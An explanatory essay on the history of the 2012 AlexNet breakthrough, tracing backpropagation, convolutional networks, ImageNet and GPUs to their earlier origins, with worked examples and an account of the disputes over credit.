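# The deep learning breakthrough of 2012 as a recombination of older components

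## What does it mean to say that deep learning recombined old parts?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which neural networks with many layers learn from large collections of examples. Accounts of the field commonly trace its rise to October 2012 and the third ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network later named AlexNet. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that the network, allowed five guesses per photograph, missed the correct label on 15.3% of them, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It was the only deep learning entry that year, and according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine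 Learning* (2019) there had been none in 2010 or 2011.

AlexNet's main components were older than the system itself. A component here is a method, dataset or device that existed before the system that uses it and can be described without mentioning that system. Recombination means making a new technology by joining existing components. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history for the Computer History Museum, lists deep neural networks, big datasets and graphics processors as the elements that came together in 2012. The table splits the networks into a training method and a design, which have separate histories. Its earliest dates come from works that Krizhevsky and colleagues cite, and the 1989 date comes from *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The histories of the image dataset and graphics processors follow Hsu and Understanding AI's *Why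 the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

| Component | Date | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, a procedure that computes how much each weight in a network contributed to its error, working from the output back | 1970s; widely known from 1986 | Analysis of rounding errors in computation (Seppo Linnainmaa); prediction in the behavioral sciences (Paul Werbos) |
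| Convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small filters at every position of an image | 1980; trained with backpropagation from about 1989 | Recognizing a pattern wherever it appears in the image; later, reading handwritten digits |
| ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs | 2009 | Giving image recognition programs examples of every kind of object, whatever method they used |
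| GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many simple calculations at once | 1999; open to general programming through Nvidia's CUDA system from 2006–2007 | Drawing three-dimensional video games; CUDA was for scientific work such as weather simulation |

Backpropagation and the convolutional network had been around for a generation when AlexNet won, but ImageNet was only three years old.

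### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many small ones, the neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple fixed function *f*. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's 2012 slides write the total for a neuron with three inputs as

x = w₁f(z₁) + w₂f(z₂) + w₃f(z₃),

where each f(z) is the output of an earlier neuron and each w is a weight. The neuron then hands on f(x). In AlexNet f(x) was max(0, x), so a negative total became zero. With incoming values of 2, 1 and 3 and weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.2, the total is 0.6 and the neuron's output is 0.6. A weight therefore sets how much one neuron's output counts in the next neuron's sum, and in which direction. Neurons sit in layers. The first layer receives the brightness and color of the pixels, and the last gives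 a probability for every possible label.

Parameters are the numbers in a network that training determines. Nearly all of them are weights; the rest are constants that some neurons add to their totals. According to Understanding AI, a document-reading network that Yann LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 parameters, and AlexNet had 60 million.

To improve the parameters one needs a measure of how wrong the network is. This is the loss. For a single photograph AlexNet's loss amounted to

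L = −log p,

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If p is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1. If p is 0.5 it is about 0.7, and if p is 0.01 it is about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. Training lowers the average of this number over the training photographs.

The gradient gives the direction in which to move. For each weight it holds one slope, ∂L/∂w, which measures how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. The basic rule is to take a small step downhill:

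new w = old w − ε · ∂L/∂w,

where ε, the learning rate, is a small number. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 the weight drops by 0.02. (AlexNet's rule had two further terms, one of which carried over part of the previous step.) One could estimate the slopes by nudging the weights one at a time and watching the loss, but that would take 60 million separate trials for every step. Backpropagation gets all the slopes in one sweep from the last layer to the first, which is why so much of this history turns on it.

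A training run is the whole process of turning random starting weights into a finished network. The program takes a batch of examples, computes the loss and the gradient, adjusts every parameter slightly and repeats this with the next batch. AlexNet trained on batches of 128 photographs and went through its 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, making roughly 840,000 adjustments. The run took five to six days on two graphics cards. Training requires many labeled examples and a lot of arithmetic, so a dataset and a chip can be components of a learning system just as a method can.

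After training, the network is tested on photographs that it has never seen. Labeling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much, so the contest's organizers labeled one per image. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a photograph that contains a strawberry and an apple but carries only the label "strawberry". Nothing in the photograph shows which of the two the official label names. The organizers therefore let each program give five labels and counted the answer as correct if the official label was among them. Top-5 error, on which the figures above depend, is the share of test images for which all five guesses are wrong. Guessing five different labels at random would give an error of 99.5%. The organizers also tried top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, and a version that penalizes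 mistaking a dog for a ship more than mistaking one breed of dog for another. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organizers used top-5 alone.

### Inventions as combinations

The idea that new things are new arrangements of old ones is about a century old. The economist Joseph Schumpeter made it the center of *The Theory of Economic Development*. Kurz (2012) points out in *Schumpeter's New Combinations* that the book first appeared in German in 1911, though its imprint says 1912. Schumpeter defined production as combining the materials and forces within reach, and development as carrying out "new combinations". These include new goods, methods of production, markets, sources of supply and ways of organizing an industry. A new method need not rest on a scientific discovery. It usually takes its means of production from an existing use, much as AlexNet's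 builders took theirs from the market for video games. Schumpeter excluded changes that come through continuous small steps, and gave the example that adding more mail coaches never produces a railway.

Schumpeter was writing about enterprise, but the American sociologist William Ogburn applied a similar thought to inventions themselves in *Social Change* (1922). Ogburn observed that the telegraph's electricity, coils and batteries were all familiar, and that the novelty lay mostly in putting them together. He also listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and took the list as evidence that the existing stock of knowledge does much to determine what comes next. The steamboat looked close to inevitable once the boat and the steam engine existed. Ogburn was more careful about dates. The airplane needed a light and powerful engine, but it needed many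 other things too, and he thought it very hard to list such conditions fully enough to explain why nobody had invented it ten years earlier.

The economist W. Brian Arthur makes the most general version of this claim in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*. He holds that existing technologies make every new one possible. The jet engine needed compressors, gas turbines and sufficiently precise machine tools. The polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA, joined known methods for isolating DNA, separating its strands, attaching short starter sequences and rebuilding the double strand. Arthur argues that even penicillin relied on existing processes to isolate, purify and produce the active substance before it could become a therapy, though it is an apparent exception because it seems to have begun with something Alexander Fleming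 noticed in a mold. He concedes that deciding which of the many techniques behind an invention count as its parents is partly a matter of taste.

### Three readings of the claim

"Deep learning recombined old parts" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

On the weak reading, every part of AlexNet had a predecessor. One part without a predecessor would refute this, but such a part is hard to find. Perhaps the best candidate is dropout, which Hinton's group had introduced only in 2012. For each training example, dropout switches off each neuron in certain layers with probability one half. Yet Krizhevsky and colleagues present it as a substitute that takes less computation than averaging the predictions of many models, an established practice. They take the name "rectified linear unit", for a neuron that uses max(0, x), from a 2010 paper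 by Vinod Nair and Hinton. They also compare their way of damping neighboring neurons to an earlier scheme and to inhibition between real neurons.

So the weak reading holds, but it doesn't distinguish 2012 from any other year. If Arthur is right, it is true of the jet engine, penicillin and probably every other invention. It is also hard to refute, because historians can choose which earlier work counts as a source, and a determined one can always find something. To learn anything specific about deep learning, one has to ask how old each component was, what it could already do and how much work it took to combine them.

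Those questions matter under the stronger reading, which holds that the components were sufficient for the result and available well before 2012, so that only some cheap input or the act of joining them was missing. Two sources support this reading. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks of the 1990s and was simply far larger. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues conclude from the disappointments of the 1980s that deep networks had needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation.

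That diagnosis also weakens the stronger reading. If the missing pieces were data and computation, then two of the four components were not available in the 1980s, and the reading holds only if one counts them as cheap inputs. CUDA reached programmers in 2007 and ImageNet came out in 2009, so all four components in the table had coexisted for only about three years when AlexNet won. Anyone who says "well before 2012" has to argue that somebody could have collected the photographs sooner or managed with fewer.

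A late technical invention without which the network fails would also count against the stronger reading. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, lists several candidates among the things that mattered: the function max(0, x), dropout, and progress in choosing starting weights and in optimization. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, also lists algorithmic advances alongside data and GPUs, and suggests free, high-quality software as a possible fourth cause. But being on a list does not show that an item was indispensable. To test that, researchers use ablation, which means removing or changing one part of a system, training it again and measuring the difference. Depth evidently mattered in AlexNet, because top-1 error rose by about two percentage points when its builders removed any one of the middle layers, even though no convolutional layer held more than 1% of the parameters.

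Their test of max(0, x) is harder to interpret. On a small network and a small set of images, it reached a given training error six times faster than the older function tanh, and they wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet using traditional neurons. This would count against the stronger reading if the function had been a late invention, but *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* notes that only its wide use in deep networks came late. If the same factor held for AlexNet, training it with tanh would have taken about a month instead of five or six days. That is a serious handicap for people who must try many versions, but patience or a few more graphics cards could have reduced it. Dropout is the more awkward case. Without it, AlexNet overfitted substantially, doing much better on its training photographs than on new ones.

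Ablation measures only what a part adds when all the others are present, and those amounts need not add up to the total improvement. Without ImageNet, the graphics cards would have had little data to process, and without the cards, training on ImageNet would have taken far too long. Each element needed the others, as Hsu remarks, so no experiment can divide the credit into shares. An experiment could still test directly whether older methods were enough, by training a network on ImageNet with only the methods published by some earlier date. A score near AlexNet's would favor the stronger reading, and a score near the runner-up's would count heavily against it.

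On the predictive reading, someone who had surveyed the components in, say, 2010 could have foreseen the breakthrough. This does not follow from the stronger reading, because all the components may be known while nobody can tell which of them belong together. A hundred components allow 3,921,225 different sets of four, almost all of them useless. Arthur expects all future technologies to derive from present ones, but adds that they may do so in no obvious way.

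Only statements from before the event can test the predictive reading, since the right four components look obvious afterwards. Surprise among well-informed people counts against it. In a memoir cited by Understanding AI, Fei-Fei Li, who led the making of ImageNet and started the contest, recalled that most of the field had seen the neural network as a dusty museum piece. In the reading's favor, Hsu reports that Sutskever believed neural networks would perform better with more data and in 2011 persuaded Krizhevsky to try one on ImageNet. Sutskever's success shows that foresight was possible for at least one person. Whether it came from knowing the components depends on how many other people knew them equally well and chose a different approach.

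## Where did backpropagation and convolutional networks come from?

AlexNet's two oldest components have separate origins. Engineers, numerical analysts and psychologists discovered backpropagation independently, several of them while working on problems unrelated to neural networks. The convolutional network began as an attempt to imitate animal vision. By 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had combined the two to recognize handwritten digits. The delay before this combination and the longer one between it and AlexNet in 2012 both need explaining.

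### Backpropagation by hand

The smallest network that shows backpropagation has one input, one hidden neuron (a neuron between input and output) and one output neuron, connected in a row. The input is 1, the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, and the target is 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, the neurons are linear, so each passes on its total unchanged. The loss is half the squared error, as in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), rather than AlexNet's −log p.

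The forward pass runs from the input to the loss:

h = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

y = 2 × 0.5 = 1

L = ½(1 − 0)² = 0.5

The backward pass starts from the loss L, whose slope with respect to the output y is y minus the target, which is 1. The weight w₂ multiplies h, so its slope is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The hidden neuron affects the loss only through w₂, so the slope for h is 1 × 2 = 2. The weight w₁ multiplies the input, so its slope is 2 × 1 = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and w₂ from 2 to 1.95. The new output is 0.585 and the new loss is about 0.171, roughly a third of the old one.

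In a realistic network, a neuron applies a curved function to its total, so the backward pass also multiplies by the curve's slope at that total. A neuron can also feed several later ones, and the backward pass then adds up the slopes that come back from all of them.

Backpropagation saves work by reusing slopes it has already calculated. It would use the hidden neuron's slope of 2 for every weight below that neuron, however many there were. One could instead follow each path from a weight to the loss and multiply the slopes along it, but the number of paths typically grows exponentially with depth, as the mathematician Andreas Griewank explains in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012). (Reverse mode is the mathematicians' name for the procedure.) The backward sweep crosses each connection once. For a calculation made of additions and multiplications, getting all the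 slopes takes at most three times as many multiplications as the calculation itself, whether there are two weights or 60 million. The procedure needs extra memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them.

### From flight paths to neural networks

Control theorists had the core of backpropagation by the early 1960s. They wanted to choose the series of actions, such as the thrust of a rocket at each moment, that best brings a system to its goal. An early action affects the final result through every state that follows it, so it makes sense to compute the slopes backward from the end of the flight. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson published such methods in 1960 and 1961, and Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation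 in 1962. *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) showed that training a neural network is a standard control problem, in which layers correspond to moments in time and weights to actions. The early methods were narrower than modern backpropagation, though. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) notes that they passed slopes only from one stage to the stage before it, without handling links that skip stages or saving work where links are missing.

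Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, found the general method while studying rounding errors. A computer stores numbers to limited precision, so each step of a long calculation adds a small error, and Linnainmaa wanted to know how these errors affected the final result. Each error changes the result by approximately its size times a slope, the rate at which the result changes with that intermediate value. He therefore needed the slopes for all the intermediate values, and in his 1970 master's thesis he computed them by working backward from the result. This worked for any calculation that can be broken into elementary steps. But the thesis was in Finnish, Linnainmaa published parts of it in English only in 1976, and he did not promote it as an efficient way to compute gradients. Griewank says there was little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s.

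Backpropagation would have helped the neural network researchers of the 1960s. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the best-known learning machines of the decade, the perceptrons, usually wired the first layer at random and trained only the second. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained single neurons by gradient descent, then spent years failing to train two layers. *Backstory of backpropagation*, an online essay that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, finds this hard to explain, but the immediate obstacle was that their neurons put out one of two values, depending on whether the total input crossed a threshold. The slope of such a function is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a backward pass, which multiplies by the slope, gives the earlier weights no gradient. Widrow later said that backpropagation needs a smooth neuron and that nobody knew anything about that at the time.

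Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, dropped the neuron's all-or-nothing threshold in about 1971. By his own account, he had been trying to turn Freud's notion of psychic energy, which flows back from an effect to its cause, into equations. He asked Marvin Minsky of MIT to support the work. Minsky declined, saying that biologists thought a neuron either fires or does not, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who said otherwise. Werbos's committee first doubted that the method would work, then judged it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He got the degree in 1974 by using the method to fit a forecasting model of nationalism, in a thesis whose title referred to prediction in the behavioral sciences. He lent the thesis to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, but it got buried under other papers on Kanal's desk. Kanal later wondered whether he would have read it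 if the title had mentioned neural networks. Werbos did not publish an application to neural networks until 1982.

That same year David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, worked out the procedure without knowing of Werbos. His invention was partly a recombination of earlier ideas. He knew Rosenblatt's rough scheme for sending errors backward and Widrow's rule for training one layer. He extended Widrow's rule to several layers and replaced the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve.

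Geoffrey Hinton, who was collaborating with Rumelhart, argued against backpropagation. His first objection was that if all the weights start equal, the hidden neurons receive identical corrections and never become different. Small random starting weights prevent this. His other objection was that training would get stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small step raises the loss although much better weights exist elsewhere. He spent more than a year on a rival design, the Boltzmann machine, before returning to backpropagation in what he called a moment of desperation. None of his students would program it, so he did it himself in a weekend.

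The paper that Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published in *Nature* in October 1986 made the method famous, largely by showing what hidden neurons can learn. One of their networks had to judge whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetric about its middle, which is impossible without a hidden layer. With two hidden neurons, it learned to do this after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. The weights on mirror-image inputs were equal and opposite, so symmetric rows canceled out. Another network learned facts about who was whose aunt, father or wife in two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Trained on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right. Its hidden neurons came to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the input gave each person only an arbitrary code. Rumelhart and colleagues found that bad local minima rarely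 caused trouble, and then only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, where adding a few more opened ways around them.

### Convolution and weight sharing

The design of AlexNet goes back to neuroscience. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two types of cell in the visual cortex, which inspired later networks, according to Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). Simple cells respond to an edge of a certain orientation at a certain place, while complex cells respond to such an edge anywhere within a small region. Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, described a network based on these two cell types, the neocognitron, in 1979 and published it in English in 1980. It alternated convolutional layers with downsampling layers, which shrink the convolutional layers'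 output so that exact position matters less.

A convolution applies the same filter at each position in its input. For example, a filter with the weights −1 and 1, applied to each neighboring pair in the row of pixels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The 1 marks the edge where dark turns to light. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the 1 moves with it, so the network does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like at each position.

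Sharing weights makes a large difference in two dimensions. Suppose a layer turns an image of 32 by 32 pixels into an output of 28 by 28. If every output neuron has its own weight for every pixel, the layer needs 1,024 × 784 = 802,816 weights. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels fits into the image at 28 by 28 positions. If the layer uses the same filter at every position, it needs only 25 weights, and 19,600 multiplications instead of 802,816. Real networks use many filters per layer because each filter finds only one kind of pattern, but a hundred filters would still need only 2,500 weights.

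With fewer weights, a network also needs fewer examples to learn them. But sharing weights assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one part of the input is worth detecting everywhere. That assumption is reasonable for photographs and digits but would be a poor one for the columns of a tax form.

Training shared weights with backpropagation takes one extra step. The program computes a slope at each position as if the weights were separate, then adds the slopes and changes the shared weight once. Rumelhart and colleagues had already given nearly this rule in 1986, for networks that run repeatedly on their own output and so use the same weights on each pass. They averaged the slopes instead of adding them, which only changes the size of the adjustment. Anyone who knew both their paper and Fukushima's network had most of what was needed to combine the two.

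Several people quickly combined backpropagation with convolutional networks. Schmidhuber credits Alex Waibel with combining convolution, weight sharing and backpropagation for speech in 1987. In an August 2025 post reproduced by the cryptocurrency platform OKX, he adds that Wei Zhang and colleagues trained two-dimensional convolutional networks to recognize characters in 1988. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) followed with digits from the US mail. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* reports an error rate of 1% when the network could reject about 9% of the digits as too uncertain. They aimed to minimize the number of free parameters without weakening the network too much. A Bell Labs patent application from November 1989 covers a network with about 90,000 connections but only some 2,600 free parameters, according to AI Archaeology's *Bell Labs Filed a Patent in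 1989 That Described Weight Sharing*.

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) stressed that a single network learned the entire task, from the image of the digit to the final classification. Andrej Karpathy reran the experiment and, in his blog post *Deep Neural Nets*, finds the paper remarkably modern apart from its scale, with 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels and about 1,000 neurons. By 1998, LeCun's network for reading documents had 60,000 parameters.

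### Why interest faded

Although the digit readers worked, most machine learning researchers turned to other methods in the 1990s. According to one account quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), they lost interest because support vector machines did better on one benchmark, handwritten digits, which had been the classic success of backpropagation. A support vector machine treats each example as a point in space and finds the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest gap to the nearest points. The training problem has one best solution, so training cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum, and a few thousand examples can be enough. Large networks had little chance to show an advantage on datasets of that size.

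Many people also thought that large networks were a mistake in principle. In the mid-1980s Terrence Sejnowski used backpropagation to train NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights. Critics told him that a network with so many weights would just memorize the training examples, but it generalized well. Minsky said in a 1991 interview that backpropagation typically took 100,000 repetitions and could not learn anything difficult. Funding was also a worry. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) describes these years as the second "AI winter", which followed disappointment with expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules.

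Deep networks were also hard to train for a mathematical reason, which Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, analyzed in a thesis of June 1991, as the blogger akmaier recounts in *Five Months in Munich*. Along a chain of neurons, the slope that reaches an early weight is a product with one factor for each layer, and each factor is a weight times the slope of a neuron's curve. The usual S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is never steeper than 1/4. If the weights are 1, ten layers shrink the slope by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the first layers hardly learn, a problem called the vanishing gradient. If the factors are larger than 1, the slope grows instead. Ten factors of 2 multiply it by 1,024, and training becomes unstable. Hochreiter proposed connections with a weight of exactly 1, since a product of ones stays at 1. AlexNet's function max(0, x) helps in a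 related way, because its slope is 1 for every positive x.

Vanishing gradients better explain why hardly anyone built much deeper networks than why neural networks declined. People abandoned even LeCun's digit readers, which had few layers and trained well. The problem was worst in recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves and so act like a network with one layer for every time step.

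### The revival of 2006

Hinton had never liked backpropagation much and kept working on relatives of the Boltzmann machine. One of them, the deep belief network, helped bring deep networks back in 2006. The trick was to train one layer at a time without labels. The first layer learns to represent the raw data compactly, the second learns to represent the output of the first, and so on. Backpropagation then adjusts the whole network using labeled examples. The early layers already detect something useful, so it matters less that the gradient reaching them is weak.

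Schmidhuber says that he introduced this kind of pretraining in 1991, with a stack of recurrent networks in which each one predicted its next input and passed only the inputs it failed to predict to the network above. By 1993 the stack could solve a task that required more than 1,000 successive steps of computation. He argues that the justification offered in 2006 was essentially the same as his.

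Pretraining turned out to be unnecessary, although before 2010 it had led many researchers to believe that deep networks needed it. Then Dan Ciresan and others in Schmidhuber's group trained deep networks with plain backpropagation on graphics processors and set a record on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This account is Schmidhuber's, and he has an interest in making the work of 2006 look unimportant, but AlexNet is evidence for it, since Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used no pretraining either. So the method that revived the field is not among AlexNet's components. It may still have mattered a good deal, by giving some researchers a reason to work on deep networks when few others did.

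### The argument over credit

Popular accounts of deep learning usually center on Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Schmidhuber has disputed these accounts for more than a decade. He gave his own account of backpropagation's origins in *Who invented backpropagation?* (Schmidhuber, 2014). In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he complained that a review by the three laureates cited their own papers on backpropagation without mentioning its inventors. His 2022 history goes further and alleges misattribution and plagiarism, intentional or not, throughout the field. He credits Linnainmaa with backpropagation and Fukushima with the basic convolutional network. He also dates max(0, x) to a 1969 paper by Fukushima and traces dropout to a 1990 method of Stephen Hanson's. He has since extended the dispute to newer designs, including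 transformers and, in *Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025), networks with shortcuts between layers.

Hinton agrees with him on the main charge. In a 2020 Reddit reply, reported by Synced (2020), Hinton wrote that press claims that he invented backpropagation were "completely wrong", and called it a rare case of an academic feeling he had received too much credit. Rumelhart conceded in 1995 that his group should perhaps have searched harder for precursors, but said they hadn't known there were any. The 1986 paper credits David Parker and LeCun with finding variants independently, but its four references include neither Werbos nor Linnainmaa.

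*Backstory of backpropagation* offers a different defense, by distinguishing being first from starting the line of research that followed. Linnainmaa was earlier, but hardly anyone cited his thesis before the 2010s, so neural network research does not descend from it. Rumelhart was late, but nobody had to reinvent the method after him. The essay credits Werbos with both being first and starting the later research. One objection is that Werbos's thesis also had few readers before the 1980s, but he was at least trying to train networks.

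Schmidhuber's dates for these two methods mostly hold up. Griewank, who has no stake in the dispute, confirms Linnainmaa's part, and Dreyfus complained of a rediscovery as early as 1990. Schmidhuber's account is less reliable about influence, and his claims about his own group need outside support. (He acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest and says he knows the history better than others do.) But others have also complained about neglected work. Durham University's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI* (2024) criticizes the reception of that year's Nobel Prize in physics, awarded to John Hopfield and Hinton, for overlooking Fukushima and Shun'ichi Amari. In 1967 Amari proposed training networks of many layers by gradient descent, and in 1972 he published a learning rule mathematically equivalent to Hopfield's 1982 rule. The article also says that the Japanese and North American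 groups reached their conclusions independently.

The earliest date for a component of AlexNet shows when it became possible, but someone could realistically have used it only once it reached the people who build neural networks. Backpropagation dates from 1970 but did not reach them until 1986.

### What repeated invention implies

Backpropagation was invented independently more than once, so it would have fit Ogburn's list of such inventions. Griewank names several more people who found it. The chemical engineer Ostrovskii used the method about five years before Linnainmaa. Bernt Speelpenning reached it in 1980 while trying to generate efficient computer code. Griewank himself arrived at it in 1987, when a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient took substantially more computation than the function itself. Evidently, many people could find the method once they had calculus,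 computers and a long calculation to differentiate.

The repeated invention of backpropagation calls for some caution, because historians look for forerunners only of methods that became important. Nobody knows how many equally obvious procedures people invented five times and then forgot. The inventions also differed, and whether Kelley's counts as backpropagation depends on how general the method has to be.

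Researchers reinvented backpropagation partly because earlier work circulated poorly. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery, and Werbos's work went unappreciated until Parker came across it. So most of the people who needed backpropagation in 1975 could not have adopted it as an existing component, because they didn't know about it.

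The neocognitron was seven years old when backpropagation became widely known in 1986, and within three years Waibel, Zhang and LeCun had each trained a convolutional network with backpropagation. This speed is some of the best evidence for the stronger reading, that joining the parts was the easy step. The combined design then existed for 23 years before AlexNet won, so something other than the difficulty of combining the parts must have caused the second delay.

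Several people who knew about backpropagation early on did not think much of it. Rumelhart brought slides on backpropagation and another topic to a 1983 meeting in Pittsburgh, and at the last minute chose to talk about the other topic. Hinton preferred Boltzmann machines. Minsky remembered Werbos's idea but considered it impractical. Their doubts were reasonable, because the method was slow and its results were modest on the computers and problems of the time. The remark in the 1986 paper that extra connections help a network escape bad solutions hinted that larger networks might do better, but testing this properly would have taken far more examples and computation than anyone then had.

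## Where did the labeled images come from?

The labeled images came from ImageNet, which was itself a recombination of resources that were not set up to train image recognition programs. Fei-Fei Li's group, then at Princeton University, took the categories from a dictionary, the photographs from web search engines, and the labels from people who did small paid tasks online.

The dictionary was WordNet, which the psychologist George Miller developed at Princeton in the 1980s. It groups words with the same meaning into sets, each standing for one concept, and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. A husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to carnivore and mammal. WordNet has around 80,000 noun concepts. The labelers worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, then a new online marketplace for small tasks.

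### Why Li wanted more images

In the early 2000s, Li worked on methods that learn a category from a few examples because, as she later explained, the web had few images and digital cameras were expensive. *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), a critical history of ImageNet, traces her move to large datasets to a meeting with Christiane Fellbaum, the president of the WordNet Consortium. Fellbaum mentioned an abandoned project to find one picture for every concept in WordNet, and Li decided to collect hundreds for each.

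In the slides of their retrospective talk *Where have we been?*, Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng (2017) use overfitting to explain the bet on large datasets. A flexible model can capture how much dogs vary when a simple one cannot, but if it has few examples, it learns their accidental details and fails on new photographs. More examples reduce this risk, so Li and Deng wanted the field to shift its attention from models to data. Their argument is not specific to neural networks.

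Senior colleagues at Princeton told Li that the project was too ambitious for a junior professor. Reviewers rejected her applications for federal funding, and some commented that the proposal's only redeeming feature was that she was a woman. (The story comes from a 2017 news article about Li, so it probably reflects her own recollection.)

Whatever one thinks of the reviewers, the project did look impractical. Li first hired undergraduates to do the labeling. Li and Deng give the calculation that ended this plan, which assumed 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidate images for each, three checks per image and two checks per second:

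40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600,000,000 seconds, or about 19 years.

That estimate assumes one person working around the clock. At 40 hours a week, the work would take about 80 years, and dividing it among hundreds of students would not have lowered the cost. The second plan was to have a program sort the images first, so that people would have less to do. The group dropped this plan too, because the labels could be no better than the best programs of the time, and the goal was to train better ones. The group then found Mechanical Turk, where 49,000 people from 167 countries worked on ImageNet between 2007 and 2010.

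### From a word to a labeled photograph

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) describe filling a category by first sending its WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so they needed more queries. If a category's WordNet definition contained the word for a broader concept, they also searched for the synonyms with that word added. WordNet defines a whippet as a small slender dog of greyhound type, so they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They then repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidate images for an average category, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

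Workers removed the candidate images that did not show the intended object. Each worker saw a set of candidates with a definition of the object and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained it, even if it was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Workers made mistakes, and some ignored the instructions, so several people voted on each image.

The number of votes depended on the category. For each category, the group took a random sample of images and had at least ten people vote on each one. They used these votes to estimate how reliable a smaller number of votes would be. Two yes votes with none against meant a probability of 0.97 that an image showed a cat, but only 0.83 that it showed a Burmese cat. Three yes votes raised these figures to 0.99 and 0.90. Two yes votes and one no gave 0.85 for a cat, the same as a single yes. For the remaining images, the program collected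 votes until the probability reached a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, two yes votes would be enough for a cat, but a Burmese cat would need more than three.

For some concepts, no image received a majority of votes. About a fifth of the categories ended up with very few images, either because the web had few or because a photograph can hardly show the concept, as with "two-year-old horse".

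To check the result, a separate group of people looked at images from 80 categories and judged 99.7% of them correctly labeled. Russakovsky and colleagues later found five errors in 1,500 test images from the challenge, which gives the same figure. A correctly labeled image could still show other objects, so the challenge allowed five guesses.

### Earlier datasets and the challenge

Antonio Torralba and colleagues had already combined two of ImageNet's three parts in TinyImages, a 2008 dataset of 80 million pictures collected by sending the words in WordNet to search engines. But nobody checked the pictures, and each measured only 32 by 32 pixels. Deng and colleagues estimated that between 10% and 25% of the images in a category were clean. The datasets researchers normally used to test their programs had clean images, but very few of them.

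| Dataset | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 (2004) | 101 | about 9,000 |
| PASCAL VOC (2010 edition) | 20 | 19,737 |
| ImageNet at publication (2009) | 5,247 | 3.2 million |
| ImageNet challenge (2010) | 1,000 | 1,461,406 |
| ImageNet (August 2014) | 21,841 | 14,197,122 |

Caltech 101 was Li's earlier work, and researchers usually trained on 15 to 30 of its images per category. The images within a category were also rather alike, which Deng and colleagues showed by averaging them. If every panda sits in the middle of the frame, the average still looks like a panda, but if the pandas vary, the average is a gray blur, which compresses to a smaller file. ImageNet's average made the smaller file in all four animal categories they compared.

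The 2009 paper set a target of about 50 million images within two years. ImageNet fell far short of that, but even the subset used in the challenge was more than 70 times the size of PASCAL VOC.

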